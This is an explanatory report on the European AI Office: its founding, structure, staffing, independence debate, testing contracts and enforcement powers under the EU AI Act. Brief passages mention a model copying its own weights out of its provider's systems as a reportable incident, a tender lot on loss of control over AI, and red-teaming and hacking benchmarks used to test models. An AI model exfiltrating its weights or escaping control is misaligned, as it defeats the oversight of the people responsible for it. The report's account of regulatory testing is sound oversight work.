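# The European AI Office: creation, structure and enforcement of the EU AI Act

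## How the AI Office was created and how it is organised

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models and coordinates the application of the EU's AI Act. It also funds AI research, promotes the use of AI in European industry and public services, and contributes to the EU's work in international talks. It belongs to the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, while the AI Act was still a draft. The Office could deal with model developers only informally until 2 August 2026, when, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it gained the power to compel them.

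### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU chose binding rules, as the legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, and places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

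The Office's powers depend on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, for instance a large language model that continues a text. A system is the product or service that people use, with an interface and other software around one or more models. ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market is its provider. OpenAI is the provider of both ChatGPT and the GPT models. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a GPT model, the firm becomes the provider of the tool and OpenAI remains responsible for the model.

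A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and not yet on the market. Providers of GPAI models must generally keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They can use a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties.

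Providers of the most capable models, known as GPAI models "with systemic risk", have further duties. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The concern is that such models could cause widespread harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 of the Act uses computing power as a proxy. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) to train it, unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after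 an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Providers of models in this class must test them, assess and reduce the large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

Supervision follows the same division between models and systems. *Article 88* of the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on GPAI models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale in their country meet EU rules, supervise most AI systems. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority's own work requires it. The Digital Omnibus has transferred supervision of some systems to the Office, chiefly those that a provider builds on its own model and those that form part of very large online platforms.

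### The decision of January 2024

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached political agreement on the AI Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Less than seven weeks later, the Commission adopted the Office's founding text, *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Parliament and Council were still examining the agreement at that point, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future 'European Artificial Intelligence Office'*, and the Act is dated 13 June 2024. In recital 8 of the decision, the Commission explained that it acted first so that preparations for the new rules could start as soon as possible. It did not need a new law to create the Office because it organises its own departments. The decision entered into force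 on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the Act.

Article 3 of the decision lists the Office's regulatory tasks. For GPAI models, the Office has to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, monitor whether providers follow the rules, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible infringements. An investigation may include collecting complaints, evaluating the model and "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Under that wording, the Office investigates and drafts the decisions that the Commission takes.

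The decision gave the Office a supporting role for AI systems. It helps national authorities exchange information and cooperate on prohibited practices and high-risk systems, particularly where a company has built a GPAI model into a high-risk system. It also has to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest digital companies. Its preparatory work includes drafting guidelines and requests for technical standards, encouraging codes of practice, and giving technical support to "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision. It also runs the secretariat of the AI Board, where representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

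In Article 2, the Commission also instructed the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the competitiveness and growth of the EU economy, in particular by working with companies and start-ups. The Office must also follow developments in AI markets and contribute to international initiatives. The decision does not rank these duties against the Office's duty to implement and enforce the Act, and it has no rule separating the staff who investigate a company from those who promote its industry.

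The Commission gave the Office no new money. Under Article 8, "in the light of budgetary constraints", its permanent officials had to come from DG CNECT staff who already worked on AI or were moved from other duties. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for the Office's other staff from its administrative budget and for its operating costs from the part reserved for AI. Because the programme exists largely to build up AI in Europe, the Office's work testing models has to compete with that aim for money. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council required that the Office be given adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the ordinary budget procedure. This requirement helps the Office argue for funds but does not guarantee any particular sum.

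### Legal status

The Office is part of the administrative structure of DG CNECT and falls under that department's annual management plan, which sets out the department's activities and resources for the year. Its director therefore answers to the head of DG CNECT and, above that level, to Henna Virkkunen, the member of the Commission responsible for technology. The Office is not an EU agency and has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. The European Commission also specified in a footnote to the 2024 decision that the AI Office is not a "European Office" within the meaning of the EU's Financial Regulation, a category that includes the EU's Publications Office.

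The AI Act takes the same approach. Article 3(47), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission set out in the January 2024 decision, and references to the Office in the Act are to be read as references to the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission develops the EU's expertise in AI through the Office. Under *Article 88*, the Commission must entrust the supervision of GPAI models to the Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission".

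A formal demand that a model provider supply information, or a fine, is legally an act of the Commission, so a provider that wants to contest it has to bring a case against the Commission. The Commission cannot hand the supervision of models to another body, but it can reorganise the Office, replace its managers or amend the decision that created it.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council described the AI Office as "exclusively competent" for certain AI systems and as the authority that adopts decisions and imposes fines on their providers. But they did not change the definition of the Office in Article 3(47), so the new powers over systems, too, legally belong to the Commission, and the Office has more work but is no more independent.

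### Units and leadership

The AI Office started mainly with existing staff. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that it would turn part of DG CNECT into the Office. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identifies that part as the former Department A. The new structure, with five units and two advisers, took effect on 16 June. The Office's director is Lucilla Sioli, an economist by training. According to Kroet's article *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, she had worked for the EU since 1997 and was the Commission's director for AI and digital industry when the set-up was announced.

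Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) names four of the first five heads of unit. The posts of head of AI Safety and scientific adviser were vacant. The office's other adviser deals with international affairs. A year later, the office had a sixth unit, for health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

| Unit | Head in June 2024 | Main work | Role |
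|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Kilian Gross | Guidance, legal acts, investigations and sanctions | Enforcing |
| AI Safety | Vacant | Testing GPAI models, assessing systemic risks | Enforcing |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Cécile Huet | Funding research and development | Promoting |
| AI for Societal Good | Martin Bailey | Uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promoting |
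| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Małgorzata Nikowska | Coordinating innovation policy | Promoting |
| AI in Health and Life Sciences | Not yet created | Uses in health care and the life sciences | Promoting |

Two of the six units do most of the enforcement, the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit. Regulation and Compliance prepared the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act and followed the negotiations until the legislators adopted it, according to *Kilian Gross*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The unit now prepares guidance and further legal acts and supports the development of standards and codes of practice. It also coordinates investigations and administers sanctions, according to the compliance firm Prighter's *The European Commission Established an AI Office to Advance EU Leadership*. The AI Safety unit oversees the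 evaluation and testing of GPAI models, particularly those with systemic risk.

The other four units mainly promote AI. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme to develop generative models and bring them into industry, as Connected Automated Driving's *EC AI Office will promote innovative EU ecosystem for trustworthy AI* (2024) describes. Counting units exaggerates the imbalance a little, since they differ in size, but AI safety staff were also a minority in June 2026, at about 40 of the Office's 140 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

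Gross, by then deputy director of the Office, was named director for enabling and emerging technologies, elsewhere in DG CNECT, in November 2025. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) gives no starting date. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed six units and two advisers in May 2026, and this structure and Sioli's position as director appear to have lasted through the second half of the year.

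### The dispute over independence

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act left enforcement to national authorities, coordinated by a European board. In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, suggested replacing that board with an AI Office. It would have been close to an EU agency, with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*. Tudorache in particular pressed hard for a European agency or office during the negotiations (Table.Media, 2024). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency* supported the idea on behalf of small technology firms, which it expected to benefit. Conservative members of Parliament and some governments had resisted earlier ideas for an AI enforcement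 agency, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*.

Parliament adopted a version of the plan in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file, its amendments would have made the Office an independent body of the Union, based in Brussels and accountable to Parliament and the Council. Its main tasks would have been to advise, monitor how authorities applied the law, mediate between them and coordinate their joint investigations. The negotiations with the Council instead produced an Office with no independence, inside the European Commission, which has direct powers over model providers. Those powers are much stronger than the ones Parliament had planned for the Office.

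The objection to the present arrangement is that the same people are responsible for two aims that can conflict. DG CNECT enforces the EU's rules on AI and, in the words of the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page, wants Europe to become "a leading continent in AI innovation". Within DG CNECT, Sioli, the director of the Office, also has both responsibilities. Her official biography, IHI JU's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, lists her as responsible for implementing the AI Act, for AI research and for two strategies to expand the use of AI. One of these, the AI Continent Action Plan, includes an effort to reduce regulatory burdens, and the Office coordinates it. A strict decision against a large provider could therefore slow a plan for which the director is also responsible. The final decision lies with commissioners who have economic and trade interests to consider.

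The effect of this on enforcement is harder to establish. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting, based on more than 20 interviews, that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. This is consistent with the objection, but does not show that the Office has spared a company. The clearest delay, to the high-risk rules, required a vote by Parliament and Council, which could have approved it just as easily if the Office had been an independent agency. The official reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

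One argument for the Commission model is speed. The Commission could set up the Office within weeks of the political agreement and staff it from its own ranks, whereas a body with its own legal personality would have had to wait for the Act and then find premises, managers and a budget. This is a good argument for how the Office was launched, but a weaker one for the period since. Uuk also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has since complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology. Voss considers the enforcement of the Act inadequate.

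DG CNECT's enforcement experience matters more over the long term. It already enforces the EU's rules for online platforms and digital markets, often against companies that also develop AI models, and it has procedures for requesting documents, hearing a company's defence and preparing fines. A new agency would have had to develop these procedures while handling its first cases.

Supporters can also point to the benefit of having one enforcer for 27 countries. The legislators gave this kind of reason in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 162*, which says the Commission should hold the powers over GPAI providers to make the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at EU level. A provider that sells the same model across the Union deals with one authority, and the EU does not need 27 teams able to test it. This is a strong argument against leaving models to national authorities,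 but it does little to settle the disagreement with Tudorache and Benifei, since an independent agency could centralise expertise just as well.

By 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* text, the Commission must evaluate how the Office functions and whether it has sufficient powers and competences for its tasks. It must also examine whether proper enforcement of the Act makes it necessary to "upgrade" the Office and its enforcement competences and to increase its resources. The text does not explicitly mention independence, although an upgrade could include it. The Commission will be evaluating its own department, and will report to Parliament and the Council, whose agreement it would need to turn the Office into a separate agency.

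## Technical staff, outside experts and cooperation with AI safety institutes

The AI Office needs engineers and scientists to supervise frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because it has to check what providers report about their own tests and sometimes repeat those tests. It employs some of these specialists, consults a panel of outside experts and pays contractors to build tests. It also works on testing methods with AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models but usually have no power to regulate them.

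### Staff numbers

In May 2024 the Commission planned an Office of 140 people, and Kroet reported that it still had to recruit some 80 of them. A year later, Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reported that the Office had 100 staff and expected to reach 140 by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the Commission's web page on the Office listed "more than 125" staff. The following month Agence Europe reported more than 140, citing Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reply to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. The web page may have been out of date, or the two figures may cover different categories of staff. If the page was current, the Office missed its target for 2025.

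The total number of staff is a poor measure of the Office's ability to test models. According to Virkkunen, most of the 40 or so people in the AI Safety unit, which evaluates GPAI models, have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Some technical staff work elsewhere in the Office. In May 2025, for example, the European Commission (2025) advertised an information technology post in the Regulation and Compliance unit.

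### Recruitment and pay

In its open calls of 2024 and 2026, the Commission sought technology specialists as contract agents, who have fixed-term contracts instead of the permanent posts of EU officials. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), a call from July 2026, offers a one-year contract that can be extended to a total of six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and a second satisfactorily, and pass a multiple-choice test that the EU uses for all contract agents. A notice for a legal officer at the same level also specifies a nine-month probationary period (European Commission, 2026).

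In the July call, the Commission is looking for people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, bypass their safeguards, study their internal workings or protect them from theft. It also wants specialists in computing hardware, auditing and forecasting. In the 2024 call, it asked for a master's degree in a technical subject and at least one year of experience.

The pay is good by the standards of public service but low for this labour market. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* gives examples from 2024. A specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month, or about €6,170 with more than five years' experience and two small children. Basic pay in this contract category runs from €4,319 to €8,009 a month, according to the EPP Group's *Expert on Artificial Intelligence*, a vacancy notice from a political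 group in the European Parliament. The top of that range is about €96,000 a year before allowances and deductions.

Hiring has also been slow. Applications for the first call closed on 27 March 2024, and the European Commission was still recruiting from it that December, according to its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). A researcher with a company offer is unlikely to wait nine months for a one-year contract.

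### The head of AI safety and the lead scientific adviser

The two posts that were vacant in June 2024 are among the most important for testing models, and the Commission took a long time to fill them. The head of the AI Safety unit manages the people who evaluate models. The lead scientific adviser is responsible for the scientific approach to GPAI throughout the Office and works closely with that unit on testing.

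The Commission did not appoint a head of AI safety until December 2025, when it chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). By then, the duties of GPAI providers had applied for four months, and the Office still had no lead scientific adviser.

The Commission advertised the adviser's post at the end of 2024 and received dozens of applications, but by May 2025 it had not chosen anyone. It told Kroet that it would prefer a candidate from a European country. In 2023 it had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after objections from politicians including the French president, Emmanuel Macron. EU rules allow the institutions to employ people from outside the Union under certain conditions, but that episode gave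 the Commission a political reason to avoid this, even though many of the leading specialists in the field work for American companies.

Alessandro Abate, professor of verification and control at Oxford, eventually became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he was appointed as the EU was beginning to enforce key provisions of the Act. Abate studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous systems and AI.

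The delay drew criticism some 100 days after the Office was set up. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, urged the Commission to look for the adviser outside its own ranks. They argued that good scientists would not join an office without a respected scientist at the top, so a weak appointment would harm all later hiring. They thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed such a scientist, and pointed out that one could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. The British and American institutes had faced the same competition but hired faster. Within three months of its foundation, the UK institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier AI companies, and the US institute had recruited the former OpenAI researcher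 Paul Christiano as head of AI safety in a similar time.

The Commission eventually chose an outside scientist as adviser, as Petropoulos and Reddel had asked, but at least 18 months after the Office's units began work. It chose a policy specialist to head the AI Safety unit. That is a defensible choice for a manager in a regulatory body, but it leaves the unit more dependent on the adviser and on its junior technical staff for scientific judgement.

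### The dispute over resources

The think tank Pour Demain argues more broadly that the Office's projected staff and budget are too small for the enforcement work ahead. According to Lawfare, it recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise GPAI models. The article adds that the Commission's Digital Services Act team started with more staff and years of experience in competition cases, and that the Digital Omnibus has tasked the AI Office with supervising AI systems as well as models.

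The AI Safety unit has about 40 people, a quarter of Pour Demain's figure of 160 GPAI supervisors. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, since lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit also work on GPAI models. The Commission's July call would add about 40 contract agents during 2027, mainly in these two units. They would include legal officers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, so even if the Commission fills every post, the Office will be well short of that number.

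The Office has grown and has filled both senior posts. Through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also gave it a legal claim to adequate resources in Article 64(3) of the AI Act, subject to the budget procedure. The Commission may postpone or stop recruitment under the July call, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

In recital 29 of the Omnibus, the legislators asked for enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise", but the contracts in the July call last six years at most. An engineer who joins in 2027 will have to leave by 2033, taking knowledge of earlier cases along, unless the Commission finds another type of post. The Omnibus does add a new source of money, as the Office may recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from companies whose AI systems break the rules. But it can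 do so only after a finding of non-compliance, so this money cannot pay for a permanent team.

### The Scientific Panel and the Joint Research Centre

The Office can also consult the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. Their experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the Office and national authorities on systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border surveillance of AI systems.

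The European Commission (2025) specified in its call for candidates that panel members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent an employer or a government. The panel gives the Office access to senior researchers who would not take a contract agent's job, but they only advise and cannot replace full-time investigators. The Commission appointed them only two months before its enforcement powers took effect, which left little time to prepare. On the same day, it appointed an Advisory Forum of companies, academics and civil society groups to advise on wider questions such as technical standards.

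The Office works with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The centre houses the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which analyses the algorithms of large online platforms to help enforce the Digital Services Act. Researchers from the Office and the Joint Research Centre have co-written a paper on how demanding model evaluations should be. According to the Commission, some evaluations give better insight into risks but need more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems. The Office will face that trade-off in each case because it has to justify what it asks of a provider and has limited staff.

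### The AI safety tender

For much of the detailed work on testing, the Office pays contractors. In 2025 it put out a tender for technical assistance on AI safety worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender has six lots, five of which each cover one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive cyber operations
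- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods to test models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

For each type of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what threshold the risk becomes serious. They then develop tests, fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure for reporting the results. They also brief the Office on new models and incidents. On request they carry out more complex work, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something harmful. The tender notice specifies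 that the new tests must be private to the Commission. If a provider trains a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, the score no longer measures the model's real ability.

The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium for CBRN risks, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three subcontractors, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the work will run for three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming in the lot on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis won the work on sociotechnical risks with the Dutch research organisation TNO, several smaller firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That work runs from January 2026 to late 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

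The tender gives the Office access to specialists in fields such as biosecurity, for whom it would struggle to find permanent posts. The funding is modest, averaging about €1.5 million per lot. The contracts started only seven months before the Office's enforcement powers, so the first cases will rely partly on methods that the contractors are still developing. The Office also needs enough skilled staff of its own to judge the quality of the contractors' tests.

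### The international network and joint testing

Article 7 of the founding decision covers international cooperation. According to CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the Office's adviser for international affairs follows up on the Commission's commitment to work closely with partners abroad.

Much of the Office's technical cooperation takes place in a network of ten members, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the European Commission, the Office and the UK coordinated a joint statement on risk assessment for that meeting. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,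 and the UK became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the third, in July 2025, the AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests with two other members, the UK (which led this part) and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the aim was to find out how much a test's result depends on its setup, more than to rank models.

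The three teams gave two open-source models hacking puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system. The puzzles came from two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The teams first ran both benchmarks with the same settings, including ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They then changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is.

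The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Higher temperatures made one model worse and left the other unaffected. The token limit did not explain why some settings did worse on Cybench. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling it to 5 million brought almost no improvement. Repeating attempts mattered more than raising the limit. On Intercode, one model solved 39 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 45. A regulator that tried such a puzzle only once could easily conclude that a model lacked an ability it would have shown on the next attempt. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which gives the Office a practical guide to how many runs to do or ask a provider to report.

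It is less clear how much the Office contributed to the design. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published record of all three exercises and uses the AI Office as its example of "execution without design", meaning that an institution runs tests that others have designed. The classification fits the record, since the UK led the work and the benchmarks came from elsewhere, although each team varied some settings. The private tests in the AI safety tender could change this, because the Office will help to decide what they measure. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, which tested models much less capable than those the Office now supervises.

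### Access to models and the case of Mythos

Testers could download the two open-source models without permission. The most capable models are usually closed, and their developers decide who may examine them and how closely. Most AI safety institutes therefore depend on voluntary agreements with companies. An institute with such an agreement has to keep the company's goodwill, which may make it reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, but it can also negotiate access to models still in development, which the AI Act does not cover. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models covered by the Act and to ask for fines if a provider refuses.

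Shortly before that change, in spring 2026, revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model led Müller to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such systems. Several weeks after the revelations, Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not supervise model providers. According to Virkkunen's reply, it supports DG CNECT and that department's cybersecurity unit, so the AI Office could benefit from the offer only indirectly.

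Approaching ENISA made sense for Anthropic if the main concern was cybersecurity. But the company chose whom to approach and when, and the Commission could not legally require access for its own AI Safety unit, although many of that unit's technical staff have a background in cybersecurity. The Office's problem in this case was at least partly a lack of legal power, which hiring more engineers would not have solved.

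## Powers over general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them

Since August 2026 the AI Office has had two sets of enforcement powers. One applies to providers of GPAI models and comes from Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the original AI Act. The other, which Parliament and Council added in the Digital Omnibus, applies to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the model it runs on. The rules on models allow technical access as deep as a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Only the rules on systems allow the Office to inspect company premises or impose a penalty for each day of delay.

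### Duties and dates

Article 53 sets out the duties of all GPAI providers on documentation, copyright and training data, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) interpreted the duty to report incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the provider's systems. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

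These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could decide which models posed a systemic risk, but it could not demand information or impose fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into line. One company can therefore have some models that the Office can already investigate and others that it cannot. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to establish which date applies to each model and to document their reasoning.

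### The Code of Practice and technical compliance dialogues

Most large providers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security to Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026.

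The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about how it works. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing.

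Signing the Code does not protect a company from a finding that it broke the law. Only compliance with harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised, creates a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission could originally have given the Code general validity across the EU through a legal act, but the European Parliament and Council removed that option in the Digital Omnibus. A company's commitments under the Code can still reduce a fine. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that it "may" count them in the company's favour, but Article 101 requires it to take them into account.

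The Office usually checks compliance through technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with a provider how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and tries to improve the company's practice. In an answer on its website, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice". It says they will continue and, if anything, intensify now that it has formal powers, which it may use where the talks are not sufficient. These talks are separate from the "structured dialogue" in Articles 91 to 93, which the Office may open before it takes a particular formal step.

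Informal talks suit an office with few technical staff, and they can begin while a company is still training a model. But outsiders cannot tell what the Office asked for or whether the company provided it. A company that answers vaguely in these talks risks little more than a formal request, whereas an incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that helped write an open letter on the subject, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to use its powers early and focus on the few providers with the most capable models. Lawfare suggests starting less confrontationally, by sending information requests to every signatory of the Code. No company could then claim that the Office had singled it out, and gaps in compliance would show up early, although the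 Office would need staff to read the replies.

Lawfare's main precedent is the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the Act's rules for large platforms taking effect, and the article argues that other platforms then took compliance more seriously. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure compliance before and after. The Commission also has a political reason to prefer talks. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

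### How a formal case can start

Under *Article 89* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Office may monitor whether providers comply with the Act and with codes of practice, and it does not have to wait for a complaint. National authorities can ask it to act, and two other groups can formally raise concerns under the Act.

The first group is downstream providers, companies that build an AI system on someone else's model. They can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, for example by withholding documentation they need. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers took effect. Complainants must give reasons for their allegation and identify themselves, which may deter small firms that depend on a model and don't want a dispute with its provider.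 Employees and others who work with a provider can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

The Scientific Panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* text. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) states that a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, which means at least 31 of the current 60. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, but it is not required to act.

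### Information requests and evaluations

The first formal step is usually a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not need to suspect an infringement. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

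Under Article 92, the Office can test a model itself on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. It may test a model to check compliance if the provider's information is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of one of the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the panel, and need not request information first.

The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. In a decision requesting access, the Commission must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, it can ask for:

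- access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that outside software uses to query a model
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it

Access may extend to every level that the provider's employees have. Someone who queries a model through an ordinary API sees only its answers, often after the provider's filters have removed the dangerous ones. With the weights, testers can study the model without those filters and examine its internal workings. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

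The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the private tests that the Office is buying from contractors.

The regulation goes further than the wording of Article 92 by including weights. The article mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Commission would have a good answer because the last phrase is broad, but no court has yet interpreted it.

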